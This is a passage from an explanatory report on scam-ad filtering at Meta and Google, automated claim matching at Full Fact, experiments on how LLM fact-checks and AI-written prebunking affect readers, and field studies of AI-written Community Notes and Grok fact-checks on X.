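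Meta has since moved in that direction. It aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Meta policy director said half of its advertisers had been through verification, though it is unclear whether she meant worldwide. Half of advertisers can account for much more than half of revenue because large companies spend far more than small ones. Even if Meta met its goal, fraud could remain common, because the unverified 10% of revenue would be about as large as the share that Meta's staff once attributed to scams and banned goods.

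Fraudsters will also adapt to verification. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found people using AI tools to generate fake identity documents. Verifying intermediaries doesn't help much either. Newly verified Chinese resellers brought in advertising at an annual rate of $240 million, and half of it broke Meta's rules.

Lawsuits followed the articles, including one the US Virgin Islands filed against Meta in December 2025. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that state's case, filed in October 2026, and earlier suits by the Consumer Federation of America and by Santa Clara County in California. One of Rhode Island's examples is an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions, which would defeat a filter that only looks for copies. *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads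 Suit* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Meta has argued in one of the cases that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content.

The most serious pressure comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It wants measures such as advertiser verification and an exchange of warnings with banks, which hear from victims after they have lost money. Meta can still reply, and it rejects the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*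 (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or almost $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue, while Meta's staff had expected penalties for scam ads of up to $1 billion.

### The fraud nobody counted

Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many scam ads the company missed. It would also rise if Meta acted on fewer user reports, because removals that follow a report make up the other 8%.

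Google suspended 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, compared with 12.7 million in 2023, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade site. The increase is hard to interpret because Google may have improved its detection, fraudsters may have opened more accounts, or both.

Outside reports give some idea of what a filter misses. Debunk.org, a small Lithuanian organisation that can send priority reports to platforms under EU law, reported pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities. In 2025 Meta took down 26,255 of these pages, which its own systems had missed. Debunk.org estimates that they had run about 5.9 million ads, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026).

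Meta also says in *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) that user reports of scam ads fell by more than 50% in 15 months. But reports can fall without a fall in scams, because users who learn that nothing happens when they report an ad may stop reporting.

Searches of a public archive can also give misleading results. Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's Ad Library, a database of the ads on its platforms, to see how many scams they could find. Meta's staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. This removed real scams, as Stone points out, but it also made the regulators' sample cleaner than the rest of the platform. Meta adapted to what its regulators measured, much as the fraudsters in the earlier examples adapt to what a platform measures.

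Loss figures come from victims, so they include frauds that no filter caught. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. In the United States, reported fraud has more than tripled since 2020, according to a letter to Meta from the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of Congress. These figures leave out victims who are too ashamed to report the fraud or haven't noticed it yet. A platform's share of losses also depends on how many people use it, so a large share alone doesn't prove that its filters are worse than those of other platforms.

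In principle, a company could estimate the total from its detector's known error rates. Ott and colleagues worked on this problem for reviews in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012). The simplest version of the calculation is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the best program from the hotel experiment flagged 14% of a site's reviews, the formula would put the share of fakes at 4.8%, given the program's measured recall of 89.8% and false-alarm rate of 10.2%. If the false-alarm rate on that site were 12%, the estimate would be 2.6%, and at 14% it would be zero. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to error rates that the researchers measured on fake reviews they had commissioned. Investigating each item in a random sample of ads or reviews would be slower but more reliable.

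### The people blocked by mistake

Companies publish even less about the honest users they block. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, that would allow for almost 200 million mistakes. The share of removals that were wrong, which is one minus precision, would be a more useful figure. Meta also says that a bug briefly more than doubled wrong removals in late 2025. None of these figures covers advertisers separately.

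Even an accurate 95% rating implies that one in 20 advertisers banned right at the threshold is honest. Some of them can be identified through appeals, but an honest seller may give up after an automated refusal, while a professional fraudster may appeal every time. A company could better estimate the share of wrongful bans by having investigators re-examine a random sample of bans without knowing the software's rating. The investigators would also need records from outside the platform, such as proof that customers received their goods.

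## Experiments with fact-checkers and readers who use machine help

A fact-check has to persuade someone, whether a reader or the politician who made the claim, while a fraud filter can stop a scam without convincing anybody. The value of a fact-check therefore depends on both the accuracy of its verdict and how fact-checkers and readers use it.

### How newsrooms divide the work

Claim spotting began with ClaimBuster and was the first job newsrooms gave to software. Many newsrooms still leave the checking itself to journalists. The British charity Full Fact is a good example because it has published how its tools work.

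Full Fact's software collects text from newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, social media and parliamentary records, and splits it into sentences. A version of BERT labels each claim by type, such as a quantity, a cause or a prediction. Full Fact discards the predictions because nobody can verify them. This labelling reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Other models add the topic, the speaker and a score for how likely the claim is to be worth checking. Staff see the highest-scoring claims each morning and decide which to investigate.

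The software also compares new sentences with claims the charity has already checked. When it finds a repeat, staff can ask an MP or a newspaper for a correction without doing the research again. Full Fact explains in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) that its first approach turned each sentence into a list of numbers and compared the lists. This often confused different people or places, because sentences such as "Unemployment fell in Wales" and "Unemployment fell in Scotland" are almost the same. The charity therefore added a step that compares names, and later a generative model that needs fewer examples to learn a new language.

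*Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) defines a match as two claims with the same truth conditions. Ambiguity also complicates matching, since a sentence with two readings has two sets of truth conditions and the earlier fact-check may have addressed only one.

In *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models*, Choi and Ferrara (2023) paired each of 1,225 false claims about COVID-19 with a very similar tweet posted within two weeks of the claim. Crowdworkers then judged whether the claim would be true if the tweet were. The tweet entailed the claim in 65% of pairs, contradicted it in 6% and did neither in 30%. A program that treated similarity as a match would have labelled 69 tweets "false" even though they contradicted the false claim. In one of the paper's examples, someone tweeted that they had connected their newly vaccinated father to Bluetooth. Taken literally,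 the tweet implies that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, but the writer was probably joking.

With the simplest instructions, the most accurate of the 2023 models agreed with the crowdworkers on 69% of the pairs, only four percentage points better than always answering "entailment". Newer models do better, and *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025) found that LLMs beat programs that only measure similarity.

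Even a very good matcher can produce mostly false alerts when few sentences repeat a checked claim. Full Fact's tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Suppose 50 of them repeat a claim that the charity has checked, and the matcher finds 90% of these while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the other sentences. Staff would receive 45 correct alerts and about 330 wrong ones. In *How thousands of helpers are training up our fact checking AI*, Full Fact concedes that its matcher still makes mistakes but gives no error rate.

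An error figure exists for a different tool, the Government Tracker, which follows the Labour government's election pledges. LLMs write questions that help staff explain each pledge, search trusted sources for news about it and summarise what they find. JournalismAI's case study *Full Fact* reports that the charity and Cambridge University raised the system's accuracy from 50% to 80%. If each item independently had an 80% chance of being right, a page with five new items would be entirely right only about a third of the time. Staff therefore review everything before publication. Among other mistakes, they found the system had treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as news about a national pledge.

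### What fact-checkers say

In Full Fact's interviews around 2020, fact-checkers mostly wanted help finding claims and evidence. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) gives the results of a later Full Fact survey, in which 15 organisations in the Middle East and North Africa filled in questionnaires before and after using its tools in Arabic. Thirteen said the tools made their work significantly faster. Twelve could check speeches live after using the tools, including seven that could not before.

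Full Fact surveyed users of its own product, and at least ten organisations that had tried the tools did not complete both questionnaires and may have been less enthusiastic. The survey didn't count the claims the software missed. The tools contributed to more than 145 published fact-checks in four months, or between one and two a month for each organisation with access.

The organisations lost that access in 2025 after Google cut its funding. Rawan Damen, who heads the network's parent organisation, said fact-checkers had gone back to slow manual work. The loss of access probably explains part of the fall in Full Fact's usage figures, from more than 40 organisations in 30 countries in early 2025 to 29 organisations in 14 countries in its *Annual Review 2025*.

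### Asking a machine for the verdict

In February 2025 Full Fact said that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because no model could answer reliably. A year later it began testing chatbots on that question. It put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing its fact-check, and asked again after publication. Benchmark studies lack a test on false claims that fact-checkers have not yet written about, and the first round comes close to one.

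The charity identified 39 major errors in five months. Of the 33 from the first round, 27 concerned a picture or video. Most of the models, for example, treated an AI-generated image of a damaged aircraft window as real. Their answers were correct after the fact-check appeared, but other errors persisted. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but added the error that he was not the mayor of New York.

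Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, so nobody can work out an error rate. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. A model may therefore not have seen the picture, although it should then have said so. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when the models could probably find the published fact-checks.

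*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes a test of a fact-checking agent. Mike Caulfield, who has worked on automated fact-checkers for eight years, tuned the agent on about 200 examples and then ran it overnight on 82 new photos from X. He judged the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found an interview that put their first meeting around 2009. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would go on sale in June 2005. In another case, it traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a press photo from a film set, showing him in a black T-shirt and a miniskirt.

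These examples are good evidence of what the agent can do, because Caulfield published its text unedited with links to the sources. They are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because he judged his own system, chose which results to show, gave no count of errors and did not compare it with human fact-checkers on the same photos. Even if all 82 checks had been right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%. Caulfield also acknowledges that many of the checks relied on older fact-checks, so some of the agent's success came from matching photos to existing work.

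Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process. This is plausible for photos, where an earlier copy often settles the matter, but his results are weaker evidence for disputed economic claims or new rumours with no written sources. He says the checks need human validation. If that took five minutes each, the 82 checks would take one person nearly seven hours.

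### Readers who see machine checks

Before testing the 15 LLMs on PolitiFact's claims, the same team studied how an early model's answers affected readers. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's opinion, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check by a human.

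ChatGPT 3.5, tested without web search in March 2023, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines true, four false and 13 unsure. At these rates, if one headline in 20 on a feed were false, about four in five of the model's "false" labels would be wrong.

The experiment measured discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. People who saw ChatGPT's opinions scored 4.5 percentage points lower than people who saw only the headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. Together they account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points, because they concerned four of the 20 true headlines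 and two of the 20 false ones.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but this comparison is less reliable than the others. The researchers added the group that saw human checks at reviewers' request, a year after testing the other groups. The human checks were also always right, so the experiment mostly compared accurate checks with inaccurate ones rather than people with machines.

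*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on an easier task, prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim before they meet it. In August 2024, 4,293 registered US voters each read an article from the right-wing news site Breitbart that promoted one of five election rumours. Beforehand, half of them read a short article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet against that rumour, and the other half read one about remote work.

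Among those who read about remote work, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who read the warning, it fell from 4.85 to 4.78. The difference is about half a point, mostly from preventing a rise. A smaller effect remained a week later, similar for Democrats and Republicans. Confidence in the national vote count was 0.19 points higher after the warning, but this faded within a week.

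The most persuasive rumour, about voter rolls, raised belief by one point among people without the warning. Its headline reported that New Jersey had 2,400 registered voters aged 105 or older. That figure may well be accurate, since registrations can stay on a list after a voter dies, but the headline is misleading because it suggests fraud.

The study tested old rumours and did not measure speed, although *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026), an account from one of the universities, presents it as a way to counter false stories as fast as they spread. The researchers refined their instructions to the model on one rumour until expert reviewers were satisfied, then used the same instructions for the other four without further edits. They found no sign that the unedited articles worked less well, but they had no human-written articles for comparison.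 The model took its facts from a US government web page that is no longer online.

In a second experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to warn 5,432 voters about election rumours just before the 2024 election, through either an article or a chatbot conversation. Belief in the rumours was 0.32 points lower immediately afterwards and 0.20 points lower after the election. The warnings reduced belief in rumours on a second topic, which they had not addressed, by more (0.48 points), probably because participants had not just read articles promoting those rumours. In both experiments, every article that followed a warning promoted a rumour, so neither shows whether the warnings would also make people doubt a true report of an election error.

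### Why the results differ

The table compares the headline experiment and the first rumour experiment with a newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026).

| | DeVerna and colleagues | Linegar and colleagues, first study | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,159 | 4,293 | 705 |
| Model | ChatGPT 3.5, no search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with official facts | GPT 5.1 with web search |
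| The model's task | Judge true and false headlines | Argue against a rumour known to be false | Judge true and false headlines |
| Comparison | People who saw no check | People who read an unrelated article | The same people's earlier ratings |
| Result | No significant change in discernment | Belief in the rumour about 0.5 points lower out of 10 | Trust followed the chatbot, right or wrong |

The most damaging mistake in the headline experiment was calling a true story false. Linegar and colleagues' model could not make this mistake because the researchers had already decided that the rumours were false, but a prebunking system that chose its own targets could.

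He and colleagues used a much newer model that could search the web, and gave it a left- or right-leaning slant by limiting its sources and changing its instructions. Participants rated their trust in headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one and rated them again. Their ratings generally became more accurate, even when the chatbot's politics differed from their own. However, people also changed their ratings after wrong or inconclusive answers. Better models should therefore help mainly by being wrong less often, since readers still have trouble noticing errors.

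There was no control group, so some of that change might have happened anyway. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), beliefs became more accurate by 0.35 on average among people who received a chatbot's replies, and by 0.1 among those who did not.

When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's opinion optional, about half of the participants opened it for nearly every headline, and the rest opened it for only a few. People who opened it were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false than people who didn't. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this is not a causal effect. People may mostly have opened checks on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation. Results from experiments that make everyone read a check may therefore not apply to a chatbot that people choose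 to consult, such as Grok on X.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use advice from AI across ten sets of decisions, including judgments of news headlines, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. In about 21 of every 100 cases it correctly disagreed with the person, and people took its advice in only 34% of those. In another 13 cases it disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of them. The advice therefore corrected about seven decisions in 100, turned about three correct decisions into errors, and left 14 errors that people could have fixed by taking it.

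On average, these people relied on the AI too little. Over-reliance was still a problem, and it is probably worse for readers who have no opinion of their own about a headline. Both problems arise because people can't easily tell good advice from bad, so telling them to trust the AI more or less would replace one kind of mistake with the other.

Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement that avoids this. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. A deceiver who knows which claims fool the software could exploit this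 weakness.

Editors who approve a machine's finished drafts are in effect receiving advice. They could instead judge a random sample of the claims before reading the drafts, to learn how often the machine is wrong and how many of its errors they normally miss.

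## Field studies of automated fact-checking on X

In the experiments with readers, researchers chose the headlines and usually made sure people saw the checks. X, formerly Twitter, is the largest place to study automated fact-checking in ordinary use. AI programs write many of the Community Notes under its posts, and users can tag its chatbot, Grok, in a public reply to ask about a post. X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can examine how AI notes fare.

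### How a note gets onto a post

A contributor writes a short note explaining what is misleading about a post and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A majority vote would let a large political group push through any note it liked, so X uses a method called matrix factorisation. It treats the ratings as a huge, mostly empty table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and describes every row and column with two numbers. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula:

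predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how much more generous rater u is than other raters, and i_n is the helpfulness score of note n. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The software learns all these numbers from the ratings, without any information about politics, but f_u matches raters' political leaning, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above.

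The software looks for numbers that make its prediction errors small, and it also pays a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on f_n, so if a shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the model mostly attributes the support to viewpoint. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's estimate, a note with k ratings gets

i_n = average unexplained rating × k ÷ (k + 9)

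where the "unexplained" part of a rating is what remains after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u × f_n. Each note in effect starts with nine ratings that say it has no merit. To appear on a post, it generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and has to pass some further checks.

Suppose that raters belong to two sides, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and that each of them would give an average note 0.5. Holding those numbers fixed, four invented notes would score as follows:

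| Ratings from side A | Ratings from side B | Share of ratings that are "helpful" | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful | 20 helpful | 100% | 0.41 |
| 36 helpful | 4 not helpful | 90% | 0.03 |
| 40 helpful | None | 100% | 0.08 |
| 10 helpful | 10 helpful | 100% | 0.35 |

Only the first note qualifies. The note that 90% of raters liked has ratings 0.5 above the baseline from side A and 0.5 below it from side B. The model can fit both exactly by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of zero, and the penalties barely change that result. The last note has support from both sides but too few ratings. X has since added a second model that can display notes with fewer ratings.

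About nine in ten notes never appear. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 waiting notes that met the main model's other requirements and found that 34% would qualify if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 69% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after three days. He proposes displaying a note once it scores at least as well as several already displayed notes on eight measures of its ratings, such as the support from each side. In a replay of past data, this rule displayed 35,945 extra notes, which raters liked about as much as those that only X's method displayed, but it missed a quarter of the notes that X displayed.

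### AI and human notes on the same posts

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers run AI note writers. These writers receive lists of posts on which users seem to want a note, and people rate their notes alongside those from human contributors. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built such a writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, a Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note. It declined 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 7% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes on the others, and software then checked each note's links, length and tone.

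The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts, and the comparison between AI and human notes uses 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. On average, 80% of an AI note's left-leaning raters found it helpful, as did 90% of its neutral raters and 73% of its right-leaning raters. For human notes, the averages were 68%, 77% and 67%. But only 13.1% of the AI notes qualified for display, compared with 18.0% of the human notes.

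Timing explains much of the difference in how often X displays AI and human notes. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings (a median of 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes), and the display formula favours notes with many ratings. When Li and Bakker compared only notes that people and the AI had written within an hour of each other, the display rates were 21.6% for AI and 22.8% for humans. That comparison, with only 405 notes, is too small to rule out a real gap of several points.

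The AI's advantage in ratings is also smaller than it appears from the percentages. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were identical 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. When each post is weighted equally, regardless of how many notes it has, the AI note had the higher official score only 46% of the time. Overall, a modest system from late 2025 seems to have written notes about as good as those of the volunteers who had chosen the same posts.

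Raters who criticised the AI notes were more likely than critics of the human notes to say that the post didn't need a note (37% against 26%). This often happened because the AI had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally. It made this mistake even though Li and Bakker had told it to look at the post's author and the audience's reactions.

### Why another study found the opposite

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study from a US think tank, covers every note from September 2025 to March 2026. Its result looks like a contradiction:

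| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one writer | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332 on the same posts | About 392,000 on any post |
| AI notes displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The biggest difference is in which human notes are counted. People can write notes on any post, including posts that hardly anybody sees, where a note will probably never get enough ratings to be displayed. AI writers can choose only from posts that users have flagged, where demand for a note is higher. When Li and Bakker counted only human notes on those posts, the human display rate was twice R Street's figure. Their own AI writer also had a higher display rate than 85% of human contributors on the whole platform.

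Another cause is that in 17.6% of the human notes in R Street's data, the writer argues that a post is not misleading. X never displays these notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out would raise the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%. The human group also includes some automated notes. Its most active member was a company, Web3 Antivirus, and Indicator, a publication covering online deception, found that the company was using an automated process to post notes about cryptocurrency scams.

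R Street also calculates a "verdict success rate", which ignores the notes still waiting for ratings:

verdict success rate = helpful ÷ (helpful + not helpful)

AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. This measure avoids the problem of notes that nobody rated, but it still compares AI and human notes on different posts. It also counts human notes that defend a post as failures if raters reject them, even though such notes could not count as successes.

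R Street's 18.0% display rate for AI notes no longer holds. AI writers at first covered a few carefully chosen posts but now cover many more, and the largest writer had a display rate of about 9% in June 2026. Part of the drop may be due to how notes were counted, since the 9% figure includes notes the program deleted.

### X's own accounts now write most of the notes

The share of displayed notes written by AI rose quickly. Early in the programme, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that became visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that all AI writers together accounted for 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in January 2026. In the first three weeks of May, it found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3%.

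At that point the operators were mostly anonymous and seemed to be hobbyists and researchers. In September, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers on the Community Notes team, described the team's own AI, the Community Writer. It had produced 52% of the displayed notes in June. The latest figures, from DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), show that in September six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all displayed notes and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers submitted. The total AI share of displayed notes is therefore somewhat above 55%.

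The Community Writer gets these results by being very selective. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, and two Grok models research those posts and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unnecessary, badly sourced or similar to earlier failed notes. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings. In June the program drafted notes about 240,000 times, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 displayed. Because it deletes failing notes early, it used only 22% of contributors' ratings.

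Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and much of the evidence supports this. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human note, not even a rejected one, and 30% had no AI note. But for every 100 notes displayed each day before AI writers, 186 were displayed a year later. If X's accounts wrote 55% of those, everyone else wrote about 84, so displayed notes from people must have fallen by at least 16%. AI may have discouraged volunteers or reached the posts first, though Indicator found that the number of active authors was already declining in 2025.

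Authorship of Community Notes was never evenly spread. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes. Now the main author is X itself, although the programme was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. Human raters can still reject any of X's notes, but they can only choose among existing notes, and X's models now determine which posts many of those notes respond to and what they address.

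Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as any other AI writer, and they have released its code. DiResta replies that X's real advantage is money. X can run its own models and search its own posts without paying, while an outsider would have to buy both, and few volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. X's notes qualify at about the same rate as those of other leading AI writers, which suggests that its advantage comes more from scale than from quality.

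### Where the facts come from

AI note writers depend heavily on professional journalists. In R Street's data, Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press, Snopes and PolitiFact are among the sources they cite most. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes cited Reuters and Snopes about five times as often as human notes did. Human notes cited X more than four times as often as AI notes did, because contributors often correct a post by linking to another one.

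DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes an AI writer she built to correct rumours about the November 2026 US elections. The program often has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish information it can't get directly. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often explain incidents on social media, where the program can't read their posts without paying. Researchers had already identified missing counter-evidence as a problem in offline benchmarks, but here the evidence sometimes exists and the program can't reach it.

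Because notes depend on professional fact-checking, they are a poor replacement for it. Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduced a notes system modelled on X's. If fact-checkers lose income as a result, AI writers will have less to cite, especially on new rumours, which no older article covers.

### Speed

A note can limit a post's spread only after the note appears. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, and Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If reposts follow the same pattern as other engagement, a note attached at that point would prevent only about 9% of the post's total reposts (0.46 × 20%). A note attached after half of the engagement would prevent 23%.

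AI drafting has sped up notes less than one might expect, because the slow step is waiting for ratings. Among notes that reached a verdict, R Street found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. The Community Writer has helped by starting earlier. When it and another writer both had notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it deleted. Its notes also received 55% of all views of displayed notes, slightly more than their share of those notes.

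Grok responds much faster than Community Notes because nobody has to approve its answers. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected requests from January and February 2026 in which users tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". The median answer took 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, 84.4% had received no note of any kind by October, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Where a note was displayed, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

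The difference in coverage arises partly because the sample contains only posts that somebody had asked Grok about. Wack and Warren also left out posts that had since disappeared. People often delete their posts after a note appears on them, so the true share of posts that received a displayed note is probably higher than 3.3%.

Grok's fast answers also have far fewer readers than displayed notes, because a note appears under the post for everyone while Grok's answer is one reply among many. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025 and found that the answers typically reached only small audiences. The answers therefore mostly help the person who asked. Only 17.8% of the requests asked Grok to verify something, and 76.8% of the users in the sample had called on it only once.

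### How accurate Grok is

Thomas Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren's summary of their 2026 paper *Fact-checking using AI*. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok 3, the version then in use, agreed with a given fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers themselves.

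The 57.9% figure measures how often Grok agreed with the three fact-checkers, not how accurate it was. Professionals often differ over how strictly to read a claim, and no checker could agree with these three much more often than they agree with each other, unless it happened to side with the majority each time. On this measure, Grok was about as good as a fourth fact-checker.

Grok could still have a serious weakness that this comparison doesn't reveal, because two checkers with the same average agreement can make very different mistakes. A human may disagree with colleagues mainly about borderline posts, while a chatbot may also get some plain cases wrong. Grok's results on the posts where all three professionals agreed would show whether Grok does this. The sample of 188 posts is also small enough that Grok could be several points better or worse than a human colleague. However, X has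 since replaced Grok 3 with newer models, which probably do better.

Grok's answers are also hard for readers to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave no support. By contrast, contributors can open the source of a Community Note before they rate it.

### True posts that people doubt

Most fact-checking targets false claims, but people also wrongly reject true ones. Wack and Warren wanted to know how often users doubt accurate posts. They had Anthropic's Claude sort Grok's answers by verdict, and two people checked a sample of 100. When a person and Claude both chose a verdict of true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a verdict was mixed.

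Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. This excludes the fifth of answered posts on which its verdict was mixed. The 51.4% figure is only as reliable as Grok's judgment. As a check, Wack and Warren asked Perplexity about a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two chatbots that search the same web can share mistakes, but the errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to overturn the conclusion that people question many accurate posts. The deleted posts also bias the figure. False posts are probably more likely to be deleted, so the share of true posts among everything users doubted was probably lower than 51.4%.

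Community Notes has no way to reassure these users. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, and they wrote 2,981 of these on the posts in the study, 27.3% of all notes on those posts. But X's rules and code allow only notes that call a post potentially misleading to appear under it, however good their ratings are. By October 2026, contributors had written about 614,000 notes saying that a post was not misleading. Only two, both from the 2021 pilot, still had the status "Helpful".

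X stopped using ratings to assign statuses to confirming notes in March 2022 because raters often replied that the post didn't need a note. It later let raters reject these notes again but not approve them for display, which X has said it plans to allow eventually. Raters do seem to value confirming notes. On the posts in the study, 60.6% of the ratings for them were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. These simple averages don't show how many confirming notes would have support from both sides.

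A rule change would help with posts that are plainly accurate but widely doubted, such as a real photograph that many people think is computer-generated. It would be riskier for posts that are accurate but misleading. A note confirming the invented post about vaccinated people's share of COVID-19 deaths would be correct about both figures but would make the post's false implication more believable. The Grok data show signs of this problem. Of the posts that Grok judged true, 1.6% had a displayed note calling them misleading. In 37% of those cases, the note objected to the framing, missing context or a side detail rather than the main claim. If X displays confirming notes, it should probably require their writers to specify exactly which claim they are confirming.

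### Ratings and truth

None of the field studies of AI notes had fact-checkers verify the notes. The studies measured whether contributors found the notes helpful, which is related to accuracy, but contributors can rate an inaccurate note helpful or an accurate one unhelpful.

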